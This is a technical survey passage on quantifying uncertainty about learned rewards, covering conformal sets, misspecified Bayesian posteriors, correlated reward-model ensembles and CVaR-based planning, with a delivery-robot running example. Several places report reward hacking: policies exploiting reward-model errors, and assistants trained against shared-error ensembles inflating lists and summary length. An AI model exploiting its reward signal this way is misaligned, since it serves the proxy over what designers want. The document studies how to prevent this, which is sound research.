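| γ | Lowest reward difference in a one-label set | Permitted miscoverage if Δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.20 | 30% |
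| 0.02 | 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 14% |
| 0.08 | −1.39 | 12.5% |

At γ = 0.08, the set can include reward functions under which the predicted winner is the worse response.

Actual coverage can be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. Liu and colleagues assigned known rewards to responses from Nectar, a dataset of prompts with ranked responses, and simulated rankings of six responses per prompt. They set α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, which requires coverage of at least 70%. The sets covered the assigned rewards 97.5% of the time when the choice model was correct, and 98.0% when the simulation swapped two neighbouring responses in a tenth of the rankings. The sets were therefore much larger than 70% coverage required, so they could tolerate these mild errors.

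### Training on the worst case

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's log-probability during training, multiplied by a constant β, as that response's reward. With a single comparison, standard DPO keeps increasing the reward difference between the preferred response and the other one, because a larger difference always fits the choice better.

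LatentCP-DPO uses additional prompts and pairs of responses without labels. For each pair, it finds the reward difference in the uncertainty set under which the model's predictions would fit people's choices worst, and trains the model to do well in that case. With a one-label set, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the objective for a positive difference m is

ln(1/(1 + exp(−m))) − 0.2m,

which is highest at m = ln 4, where the model gives the preferred response an 80% chance of winning. With a two-label set, the best difference is zero. Since the worst case concerns the fit to people's choices, the method doesn't promise a minimum return. Liu and colleagues instead prove an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, measured by reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

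Adding unlabelled pairs does not always remove this shortfall. Suppose there is only one prompt with one pair of responses, and people prefer the first response 95% of the time. The true reward difference is 2.94, but the trained model's difference can only be 1.39, 0 or −1.39, depending on the prediction set, no matter how many unlabelled copies of the pair are added.

The paper also proves a more general lower bound. With n unlabelled pairs, m_cal calibration pairs and a policy class of complexity d, there are problems in which the shortfall is at least

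c·[d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)²·(γ + 1/m_cal)].

The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second remains. In the construction, people are indifferent between two responses to a rare prompt, but a misleading pilot sample makes the pilot model strongly favour one. The calibration sample contains too few examples of the prompt to correct this. The result holds with probability at least 1/16 after such a pilot sample. It shows that the bias can persist, but not that it is large. If reward differences are at most 2 and β = 1, the constant c from the proof is about one in a million.

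In a simulation with 48 pairs of responses, the average shortfall dropped from 0.000566 with 128 unlabelled examples to 0.0000273 with about a million. The limit with infinitely many examples was 0.0000266, so a bias remained, but it was small in this case.

### Results with language models

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Nectar prompts with six ranked responses each. They used 3,000 labelled prompts for the pilot model, 1,500 to calibrate the sets, and 3,000 or 4,000 unlabelled prompts for the final training (the main text and the appendix give different numbers). They trained with three random seeds and tested on another 3,000 prompts. LatentCP-DPO predicted the preferred response in 66.6% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for standard DPO. Conformal sets of rankings based on its predictions were 2.78% smaller on average at the same target coverage.

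The experiment used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. These levels permitted 30% miscoverage, and a reward function only had to give the predicted rankings a combined probability of one third to stay in the set. Stricter settings left the sets nearly uninformative. At γ = 0.01, only 0.15% of prompts had a prediction set in which at least one pair of responses appeared in the same order in every ranking, compared with 28% at γ = 0.28.

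A smaller model reached 59.7% accuracy with LatentCP-DPO and 58.4% with DPO on human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, averaged over three seeds. With 1,200 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, although testing both methods on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. At a 90% coverage target, the average prediction set contained 1.66 labels, so at least 66% of the sets contained both labels.

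LatentCP-DPO showed its clearest benefit when Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random. Across eight seeds, DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. This suggests that the method prevents the model from fitting noise, but the experiment used α = 0.5, at which the coverage guarantee is very weak.

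They also compared their sets with the largest possible one, which contains every probability distribution over rankings. In the simulation with assigned rewards, training against this set produced 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while LatentCP-DPO reached 81%.

### Intervals on reward-model scores

Conformal prediction is easier when the data contain numerical ratings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating. They then use held-out ratings to decide how many of the intervals between these quantiles to combine. With α = 0.1, the resulting range contains the rating of a new response with probability at least 90%, provided the response is exchangeable with the held-out ones.

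The labels are helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, overall scores in UltraFeedback and severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback describes its ratings as AI feedback. The intervals therefore cover the rating the same source would give another response, which may differ from what a designer wants. If the raters consistently prefer long answers, the intervals will cover their ratings correctly and reproduce that preference.

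Pan and colleagues want intervals that are wide exactly where the reward model is unreliable, which requires conditional coverage. They prove that their method approaches conditional coverage as data accumulate if the reward model's quantiles converge to the true ones and the distribution of ratings for each response has a single peak. With a limited sample, only the marginal guarantee holds.

They don't plan for the worst reward in the interval. Instead, they reduce a response's influence on training when its interval is wide. The weight is S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance of true rewards among responses to the same prompt and N is a noise variance calculated from the interval. (The formula for N divides the full width of the interval by a normal quantile where it should divide half the width, so it overstates the noise variance by a factor of four if the errors are normal.)

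To test the intervals, they selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained:

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Conformal intervals of Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The intervals thus help identify predictions that are likely to be accurate. According to the abstract, the method also reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward signal, but the experiments only test predictions for existing responses.

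### Optimization changes the responses

The responses in a reward model's calibration sample come from an earlier model. Training then favours responses that the reward model overestimates, so the new responses are not exchangeable with those in the sample.

This is the optimizer's curse again. If the reward model's errors are independent and a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 equally good responses, a 95% lower bound on the true reward fails 56% of the time. Training can have the same effect without explicit selection, because it makes overrated responses more common. It can also produce kinds of responses that the calibration sample doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe changes of this kind may make their intervals less reliable.

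LatentCP-DPO avoids part of the problem by training on a fixed set of pairs from the same distribution as the calibration sample. However, the trained model will write its own responses, so the upper bound on its shortfall includes a factor that measures how well accuracy on the collected pairs controls errors on those responses. This factor can be very large if the pairs don't resemble what the model writes.

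The simplest repair is to freeze the new policy, collect labels for a fresh sample of its responses, and recalibrate. The fresh responses are exchangeable with later ones from the same policy on the same mix of prompts, so the coverage guarantee holds again. If the developer then uses the new intervals to train further, the policy changes and the intervals must be recalibrated.

Weighted conformal prediction can sometimes reuse the old labels. Each calibration response gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The threshold is the smallest score q such that calibration responses scoring at most q carry at least 1 − ε of the total weight, which includes the new response's weight. This restores marginal coverage if the weights are correct, the developer chose the new policy without using the calibration labels, and people would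 still rate any given response the same way.

Language models make these weights easy to compute because they assign a probability to every response, but the weights quickly become extreme. With 1,500 calibration responses, the weights add up to about 1,500 on average, so at ε = 5% the interval becomes infinite if the new response has a weight above about 79. A 100-token response reaches a weight of 131 if the new policy makes each token 5% more likely than the old one did.

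Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the level as new labels arrive. After each response, the developer updates the working miscoverage level by

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + η(ε − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the label fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers the working level and so widens the next interval. Adding up the updates shows that the observed miss rate approaches ε however the responses change. With η = 0.01 and a 5% target, it is within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labels and within about one point after 10,000. This is a guarantee about the average over the whole sequence, so the misses may cluster just after the policy changes, and the method needs a label for each response.

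Pan and colleagues include both methods in their comparison, but their test responses come from the original datasets, so the results don't show how well either method works when the policy changes.

Neither method would protect Alice's robot the first time it encounters lava. Her test maps contain no lava, so reweighting the old labels can't reveal how she feels about it. The adaptive method would widen the set only after the robot had driven into lava and Alice had rated the result.

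## What happens to coverage when the model of the human is wrong?

Bayesian, frequentist and LatentCP sets can all fail if their model of a designer's feedback is wrong. Extra feedback can then do harm, because the set shrinks around a reward she doesn't want.

Suppose a designer rates the unfamiliar ground n times. The robot assumes that each rating equals the true weight plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. In fact her ratings are also 0.2 too high on average, perhaps because she works from photographs taken in good weather. With a flat prior, the robot's 95% credible interval is the average rating ± 1.96/√n, which is also its 95% confidence interval. Its centre is too high by 0.2√n standard errors on average, so it contains the true weight with probability

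Φ(1.96 − 0.2√n) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.2√n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Coverage is 83% with 25 ratings, 48% with 100 and 2% with 400.

The ratings do not reveal the error, because an unbiased designer whose weight is 0.2 higher would produce ratings with the same distribution. The robot's model therefore fits the data perfectly.

### Wrong centre and wrong width

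*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the general result. Under conditions similar to those of the ordinary theorem, the posterior concentrates on the parameter θ† whose predictions are closest to the real data in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ converges to the same point. In the example, θ† is the true weight plus 0.2.

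With plenty of data, the posterior is roughly normal around θ̂, but its covariance may not match the actual sampling error of θ̂:

posterior covariance = V⁻¹/n

sampling covariance of θ̂ = V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ†. J is the covariance of one observation's score, the gradient of its log-likelihood. The second formula is the sandwich covariance. If the model is right, J equals V and the two formulas agree. (The paper's introduction prints the inverse of the sandwich matrix, but a later passage has it right.)

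In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model has the right centre but the wrong amount of noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the robot assumes 1, its 95% interval covers the true weight 67% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5 instead, coverage is 99.99%. These figures are the same for any number of ratings, whereas with a wrong centre, coverage falls towards zero as ratings accumulate.

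*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a version of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions, for concave log-likelihoods and log-concave priors. The Bradley–Terry model of comparisons with a normal prior meets both conditions.

### Errors that a larger set can cover

**A wrong rationality parameter.** Suppose the designer compares pairs of routes that differ only by an hour on the unfamiliar ground, and the true weight of that hour is −1.6. The robot assumes a Bradley–Terry model with temperature 1, but the designer's choices respond only half as strongly to differences in reward as the model predicts. The estimate then converges to −0.8. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval contains the true weight about 4% of the time.

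More data also leads to a worse decision. At a weight of −0.8, policy A (ten deliveries and four hours on this ground) appears to earn 6.8, and policy B (seven deliveries and one hour) 6.2, but their true returns are 3.6 and 5.4. The robot is typically uncertain enough to choose B until it has about 450 comparisons, after which it becomes confident enough to choose A.

A larger set helps here if the designer can bound the error. If the set allows for her responses being between half and twice as strong as assumed, it covers weights from −1.6 to −0.4, plus a margin for sampling error, and the robot chooses B. She could also compare extra deliveries with extra hours on the ground. Each delivery has an agreed weight of 1, so the robot could then estimate her consistency from her answers.

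A larger set can cover a systematic mistake such as the 0.2 bias, but the designer needs evidence from outside the ratings to know how large the bias might be. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases that researchers have found in reward models, including preferences for long answers, confident wording, agreement with the user and redundant whitespace.

**Inconsistent standards.** Suppose instead that the designer is unbiased overall but stricter on some days than on others, so that all her ratings on a given day share an error with standard deviation 0.5. If she gives 100 ratings over five days, their average has a standard error of 0.245 instead of 0.1. The 95% interval then covers the true weight only 58% of the time, and the radius must rise from 1.96 to 4.80 to restore 95% coverage. The robot can estimate this error by comparing ratings from different days.

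Coverage can also fail because people disagree. If half the raters give the ground a weight of −2 and the other half give it 2, their pooled comparisons suggest a weight of 0. As comparisons accumulate, the set excludes both −2 and 2.

The true reward may lie outside the robot's model class. Suppose the harm from h hours on the ground is 0.5h², but the robot assumes that it is proportional to h. After 100 ratings of one-hour routes, each with unit noise, the estimated weight is about −0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. The robot expects A to earn 8, but A truly earns 2. No single weight describes the reward on all routes, so coverage has no clear meaning, but the return guarantee still does. At a radius of 15 standard errors, the set includes a weight of −2, which gives A its true return. Any radius above 5 is enough to make the robot prefer B. With 400 ratings, both radii double because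 the standard error halves.

### Why no radius covers a missing feature

Suppose the designer also cares about flowerbeds, and crossing one lowers the reward by 1 unit, but the robot has no feature for them. The robot can take two routes. On both it makes seven deliveries and spends an hour on the unfamiliar ground, but on one it also crosses ten flowerbeds. Both routes have feature counts (7, 1), so every reward function in the robot's set gives them the same return, however large the set is.

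A third route makes no deliveries, avoids the unfamiliar ground and crosses ten flowerbeds. Its feature counts u are (0, 0), so the penalty r√(uᵀΣu) is zero for every radius r. The robot guarantees a return of 0 for this route, but its true return is −10. A larger radius can make the robot reject useful routes, but it never makes this route look worse than doing nothing.

More evidence doesn't add the missing feature. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* explains that if a prior puts all its probability on a model, so does the posterior, even if the truth lies outside the model.

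The designer could subtract a fixed amount from every route's return to allow for unknown features. This would affect the choice between driving and staying put, but not the ranking of the routes. To tell the routes apart, the robot needs a way to detect flowerbeds.

A missing feature can also distort the weights of the features that the robot has. Suppose that on the test maps, every hour on unfamiliar ground comes with a pleasant view worth 0.2, which the robot doesn't record. The robot then overestimates the weight of unfamiliar ground by 0.2. This does no harm on maps where the view is always there, but the robot will overestimate its return on maps without the view. A margin of 0.2 covers this error, because the error is in a weight that the robot can vary.

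### Reward models that share their errors

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Developers treat the spread of scores across the ensemble's models as the uncertainty.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can fail. Suppose that each of J models has errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. If no model is consistently more generous than the others, then

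variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected variance of scores across models = σ²(1 − ρ).

An error shared by the models increases the typical error of their average score and reduces the spread of the scores. With ρ = 0.8 and a very large ensemble, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.45σ around their average, but the average is typically off by 0.89σ. If the errors are normal, an interval extending 1.96 of the scores' standard deviations on either side of their average contains the true reward only 67% of the time. The earlier rule for the lowest score in an ensemble requires the true reward and the models' scores to be exchangeable, which implies ρ = 0.5.

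Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If true quality were higher by some amount on certain responses, and every model's error on those responses were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change.

Averaging the scores of more reward models does little to prevent over-optimization if the models share errors. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overestimate is √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average score's error. This assumes the errors are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, and there are 32 responses, going from five models to infinitely many lowers the bound only from 2.04 to 1.86.

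In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 models had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on new responses, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles helped. At the largest size tested, the chosen summaries beat those of the original model 90% of the time with an ensemble of different pretraining runs, 87.3% with an ensemble of different fine-tuning runs and 85.3% with a single reward model.

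But all the models shared some errors. Training an assistant against the ensemble raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses far from the preference data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They add that worst-case sets like that of Zhu and colleagues account for the limited number of comparisons, but not for what the model learned in pretraining.

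Newer studies find that reward models share errors from both their base models and their preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models. Those based on Llama favoured words about agency and those based on Gemma favoured words about communion, even with identical preference data and fine-tuning. Combining reward models built on different base models could reduce this bias. It is less likely to reduce the preference for certain language models' writing styles described in *One Bias After Another* (2026). Those language models wrote much of the widely used preference data, so the bias probably affects any reward model trained on it.

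*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine language models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors were so correlated that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Kohli also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. These models acted as judges or answered questions, so the figures may not apply to reward models.

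In Afrin and Shihab's audit of reward models and other evaluators, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error the evaluators share. If the reference were just another model of the same kind, and all the models' errors were independent, the same calculation would still give 1.6. The audit is therefore weak evidence about whether evaluators share errors relative to what people want.

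A further test used maths problems with answers that a program can check. Five evaluators scored 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and choosing the one whose lowest score was highest gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time. The difference is well within sampling error, so using the lowest score had no clear advantage over averaging.

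### Tempering the posterior

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power ω:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ω

When ω is below 1, the data count for less and the posterior is wider. In the rating example, the interval becomes ±1.96/√(ωn), as if the robot had only ωn ratings. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, choose ω as follows:

1. Draw many new datasets by sampling the original observations with replacement.
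2. Build a 95% credible region from each new dataset with the current ω.
3. Count how many regions contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Lower ω if fewer than 95% do, raise it if more do, and repeat until the share is close to 95%.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 but the model assumes 1, the right value is ω = 1/4. For the designer whose standards change from day to day, it is 1/6. The robot must resample her ratings by whole days, because ratings from the same day share errors and resampling them individually would ignore this.

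The computing time depends on the model. One of Syring and Martin's examples, with 100 observations and 200 resampled datasets, took less than five seconds on a desktop computer. Developers with a neural reward model might have to retrain it for every resampled dataset. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds up the method by giving the observations random continuous weights instead of resampling them.

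Tempering doesn't correct a bias, because step 3 uses the original estimate in place of the truth and the resampled ratings have the same bias as the originals. In the opening example, the method estimates coverage at 95% and leaves ω at 1, even when the interval contains the true weight only 2% of the time. Syring and Martin require the posterior to concentrate on the right parameter, and *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines good calibration as coverage of θ†.

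If the designer somehow knew about the bias, she could still choose ω herself. To keep 95% coverage, she would have to count 400 ratings as only 48, and she could never count her ratings as more than 96, however many she collected.

### Sandwich covariance

A single power ω changes the size of a credible region but not its shape. Suppose the robot assumes equal noise in the ratings of two weights, but the noise is actually three times as large for the second. The table shows how far each 95% region extends from its centre, in units of the robot's assumed standard error.

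| Region | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Tempered posterior | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Sandwich covariance | 2.45 | 7.34 |

The tempered region has the right coverage, but it is 2.4 times as wide as necessary for the first weight. The sandwich covariance corrects each direction separately. For a comparison, let p be the fitted probability that the person picks option 1, let c be 1 if she does and 0 otherwise, and let x be the difference in features. The agent estimates V as the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ and J as the average of (c − p)²xxᵀ, and uses V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n as the covariance Σ of its ellipsoid. If errors are shared within a day, the agent sums the scores (c − p)x for each day before squaring them.

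Estimating J takes much more data than choosing one ω, because J has 5,050 distinct entries for a hundred weights. If the designer gave all her feedback on five days, the day-by-day estimate of J would show uncertainty in at most five directions, and the ellipsoid would have zero width in the others. The sandwich also leaves the opening example unchanged, because it measures variation around θ†.

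### Contamination sets

Another approach is to assume that the model describes most of the data and to allow anything for the rest. In Huber's 1964 model, a share κ of the observations can follow any distribution. Suppose that up to 4% of the designer's ratings are mistakes, with any value between −5 and 5. If the true weight is 0 and all the mistakes are ratings of 5, they raise the average by up to 0.2. Even with unlimited data and a long-run average rating of m, the true weight can be anywhere from (m − 0.2)/0.96 to (m + 0.2)/0.96, so the interval never becomes narrower than about ±0.21.

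Using the median rating would reduce the effect of these mistakes to about 0.05. Syring and Martin show how to build a posterior for a median, using absolute errors in place of a likelihood. But if every rating is 0.2 too high, the median will also be 0.2 too high.

Without limits on the mistakes, the worst case can be infinite. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, solve this by confining the contamination to a bulk set, a region that contains most of the data. In terms of returns, their objective is

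(1 − κ) × mean return over the bulk + κ × worst return over the bulk.

The method sets the size of the bulk from held-out data. Having 95% confidence that the bulk contains at least 95% of the distribution requires at least 738 of these observations. The method was tested on inventory control, house prices and text classification.

When contamination affects outcomes, an analyst can observe them, but calibrating a bulk set of reward weights would require held-out true rewards, which nobody has. An agent could use a credible ellipsoid of radius R as the bulk, but with a normal posterior, this would be equivalent to planning with an ellipsoid of radius κR. For a hundred weights and κ = 10%, κR is only 1.1, and the ellipsoid still shrinks around the wrong reward. The bulk has to come from a source that doesn't share the bias, such as limits on what any designer could reasonably want.

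Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, plan for the worst distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the posterior's predictions. Unlike Gupta's sets, theirs include distributions outside the model. For ratings with unit variance and plenty of data, a tolerance of 0.02 allows the mean to be 0.2 lower, which is the bias in the example. This margin doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The designer still has to choose the tolerance, and she can't work out the right value from biased ratings.

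### Does an oversized set help?

One possible argument for the excess size of a 95% credible region is that it protects against modest modeling errors, since models of people are never exactly right. The table shows a test of this argument for the single weight with a bias of 0.2.

| Ratings | Coverage at radius 1.96 | Coverage at twice the radius | Coverage with a fixed margin of 0.2 added |
|---|---|---|---|
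| 25 | 83% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 48% | 97% | 97.5% |
| 400 | 2% | 47% | 97.5% |
| 1,600 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 97.5% |

Doubling the radius works up to about 100 ratings. After that the interval becomes too narrow again, because any fixed multiple of the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while the bias stays the same. The fixed margin works for any number of ratings, but the interval can never be narrower than ±0.2.

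With a hundred weights, the credible ellipsoid's extra size protects against the bias for longer. The return guarantee for policy B depends on one of these weights. At a radius of 1.645, the bias makes the guarantee fail 26% of the time after 25 ratings per weight and 99% after 400. At the ellipsoid's radius of 11.15, the failure rate stays below 5% up to about 2,260 ratings per weight. The extra size therefore does protect this policy against a modest bias, but the ellipsoid is largest when data are scarce and the bias matters least.

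The protection is weaker if every weight has the same bias. If all the true weights are 0 and all the ratings are 0.2 too high, the robot overestimates by 2 the return of the route that makes seven deliveries and spends a tenth of an hour on each of a hundred terrains. After 100 ratings per weight, this error is 20 standard errors. On average, the credible ellipsoid guarantees a return of 7.9 for this route and 6.1 for B, although both actually earn 7. A margin of 0.2 for each weight, combined with a radius of 1.645, gives both routes an average guarantee of 6.8.

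## How should the level be chosen, and how can a set be tested?

A designer who asks for a "95% set" is choosing both how much risk to accept, ε, and a rule for turning ε into a radius. With a hundred uncertain weights and a normal posterior, ε = 5% gives a radius of 1.645 for the exact return guarantee, 4.36 for the Chebyshev bound and 11.15 for full coverage. Lowering ε from 5% to 1% under the return guarantee raises the radius only to 2.33. The rule usually affects the radius more than the level does, so she should decide what the set has to guarantee before she picks a level.

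### Setting ε from the cost of mistakes

Few papers derive the level they use. Brown and colleagues use 1% in one experiment and 5% in another, and Pan and colleagues use 10%. The familiar 5% is a convention that doesn't take into account what a particular robot could damage.

A designer can derive ε if she can compare two kinds of mistake. Suppose she promises a client a return of t from a policy whose true return X is uncertain. Each unit of shortfall costs her a, and each unit above the promise costs her b, because she could have promised more. Raising t slightly costs her a if X is below t and saves her b if X is above it. At the best promise, these effects balance:

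a·P(X < t) = b·P(X > t), so P(X < t) = b/(a + b).

The best promise is therefore the value at risk at ε = b/(a + b). A level of 5% suits a designer who considers a unit of shortfall 19 times as bad as a unit of unclaimed return, and a level of 1% suits one who considers it 99 times as bad.

Deciding whether to run the robot at all requires a different calculation. Suppose the unfamiliar ground is either harmless, with a weight of 0, or harmful, with a weight of −100. Policy B makes seven deliveries and spends an hour there, so it earns 7 or −93. Its expected return is positive if the probability of harm is below 7%. With a harmful weight of −1,000, the limit is 0.7%. The probability of harm that a designer can tolerate depends on the damage, so no single ε suits every hazard.

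### What value at risk leaves out

Value at risk (VaR) applies the same ε to every hazard. Suppose the harmful weight of −100 has a probability of 4%. At the 5% level, policy A (ten deliveries and four hours on this ground) has a VaR of 10 and B has a VaR of 7, the same as if the ground were certainly safe. The robot is meant to be cautious, but it picks A, whereas an agent maximising expected return would pick B, because A's mean return is −6 and B's is 3.

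Brown and colleagues therefore use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst ε of outcomes. For continuous distributions, this is the mean return given that the return is at or below its VaR. That formula fails here, because every possible return of A is at or below 10, so it gives the overall mean of −6. A definition that works for all distributions is

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/ε ).

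For A, the best σ is 10, and the CVaR is 10 − (0.04 × 400)/0.05 = −310. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which A earns −390 and another 1% in which it earns 10.

| Harmful weight (4% probability) | Policy | Mean | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | A | 9.2 | 10 | −6 |
| −5 | B | 6.8 | 7 | 3 |
| −100 | A | −6 | 10 | −310 |
| −100 | B | 3 | 7 | −73 |

Doing nothing scores 0 on all three measures. When the harmful weight is −100, A is best by VaR, B is best by the mean, and doing nothing is best by CVaR.

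CVaR also handles spread-out risks better. In the earlier example of two terrains, each with a 4% chance of harm, VaR ranks an hour on one terrain (0) above half an hour on each (−2.5). CVaR ranks the mixture (−2.58) above the single terrain (−4).

CVaR can also be written as the worst-case return over an ambiguity set. The set contains the mean weights that result from multiplying each reward function's posterior probability by a factor between 0 and 1/ε, with the probabilities still adding up to 1. This set is convex, and a policy's lowest return over it is the policy's CVaR. In the example, the worst case raises the probability of harm from 4% to 80%, which gives B a return of 0.8 × (−93) + 0.2 × 7 = −73. For a normal posterior at ε = 5%, the set is an ellipsoid of radius 2.06, however many weights there are. CVaR is never above VaR, so this set gives a return guarantee for any posterior.

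A designer can therefore choose ε by asking how wrong the posterior's probabilities might be. If she thinks some could be too low by a factor of five, ε = 20% covers that error. If she trusts the probabilities, and the weight of −100 already expresses how much she would mind the harm, she can maximise the mean, because CVaR would count her dislike of the harm a second time.

No value of ε helps with a hazard that has zero posterior probability, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

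### Trading expected return against the tail

The method of Brown and colleagues, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), maximises a mixture of the two criteria:

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 the agent ignores its uncertainty, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. With N sampled reward functions θ₁, …, θ_N and a known environment, this is a linear program. The agent chooses the visit counts that determine u, a number σ and a shortfall zᵢ ≥ 0 for each sample, to maximise

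λ·(1/N) Σ u·θᵢ + (1 − λ)·(σ − Σ zᵢ/(εN)), subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − u·θᵢ for every i.

Brown and colleagues solved a task with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear program isn't available.

Solving for several values of λ traces a curve of policies on which the agent can raise the mean only by lowering the CVaR. In the original delivery example, where the weight of the ground has a standard normal posterior, A has a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 1.75, and B has 7 and 4.94. Switching from A to B lowers the mean return by 3 and raises the CVaR by 3.19. The robot chooses B when λ is below 0.52.

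For a normal posterior, λ only rescales the radius, which becomes 2.06 × (1 − λ) at ε = 5%. Since λ and ε both control the radius, the designer could fix either one. For lopsided posteriors, they have different effects. For example, if there is a 4% chance that a weight is −100, the robot does nothing unless λ is above 0.96.

In the first BROIL experiment, a factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a heavy tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used the 1% level. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. They report that giving up a little expected return improved the CVaR considerably.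 At the 1% level, however, a policy's CVaR is the average of its 20 worst samples, so the planner can exploit sampling error as it can with a short list of rewards.

The second experiment uses a grid of white and red cells and one demonstration that stays on white. The demonstration suggests that red is worse, but doesn't show how much worse. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and used the 5% level. When they measured return directly, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the longer route crosses more of them. When they measured return relative to the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. The choice of baseline changed how the most cautious policy behaved, as it did for the delivery robot.

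In this second task, BROIL's policies had higher mean returns and higher CVaR, relative to the demonstrator, than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst reward without considering how likely it is. The comparison used the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, with no known true reward, so it shows that the optimisation works but not whether the posterior was right.

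### Testing with simulated designers

To check a guarantee, a tester can simulate designers whose rewards she knows:

1. Choose a true reward θ*.
2. Generate the evidence that a designer with this reward would give.
3. Let the robot build its set, choose a policy and state the worst-case value.
4. Calculate the policy's true return, and count a failure if it is below the stated value.

Drawing θ* from the prior checks the average failure rate. Repeating the test with θ* fixed at one value, such as a strong aversion to lava, checks the frequentist guarantee for designers with that reward. The test should include the planning step, because planning can exploit errors in the estimate.

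If the simulated designers follow exactly the model the robot assumes, the test only checks the computation. A tester learns more by giving the designers a bias, making them less consistent, or adding a concern the robot has no feature for. She can then see how large each departure must be before the guarantee fails too often.

A failure rate of 0% when the designer allowed 5% usually means that the set is too large and the robot is giving up return for safety she didn't ask for. A few trials can't show that the set is too large, because a set with exactly the intended failure rate may also pass them all.

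| Trials, all without failure | Chance of this if the true failure rate is 5% | Highest failure rate that remains plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 4.95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 1.5% |

As with the earlier lists of posterior samples, it takes at least 59 datasets to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and so that the set is larger than it needs to be. Petrik and Russell tested credible sets on 200 datasets without a failure, so those sets were clearly too large for the 5% target.

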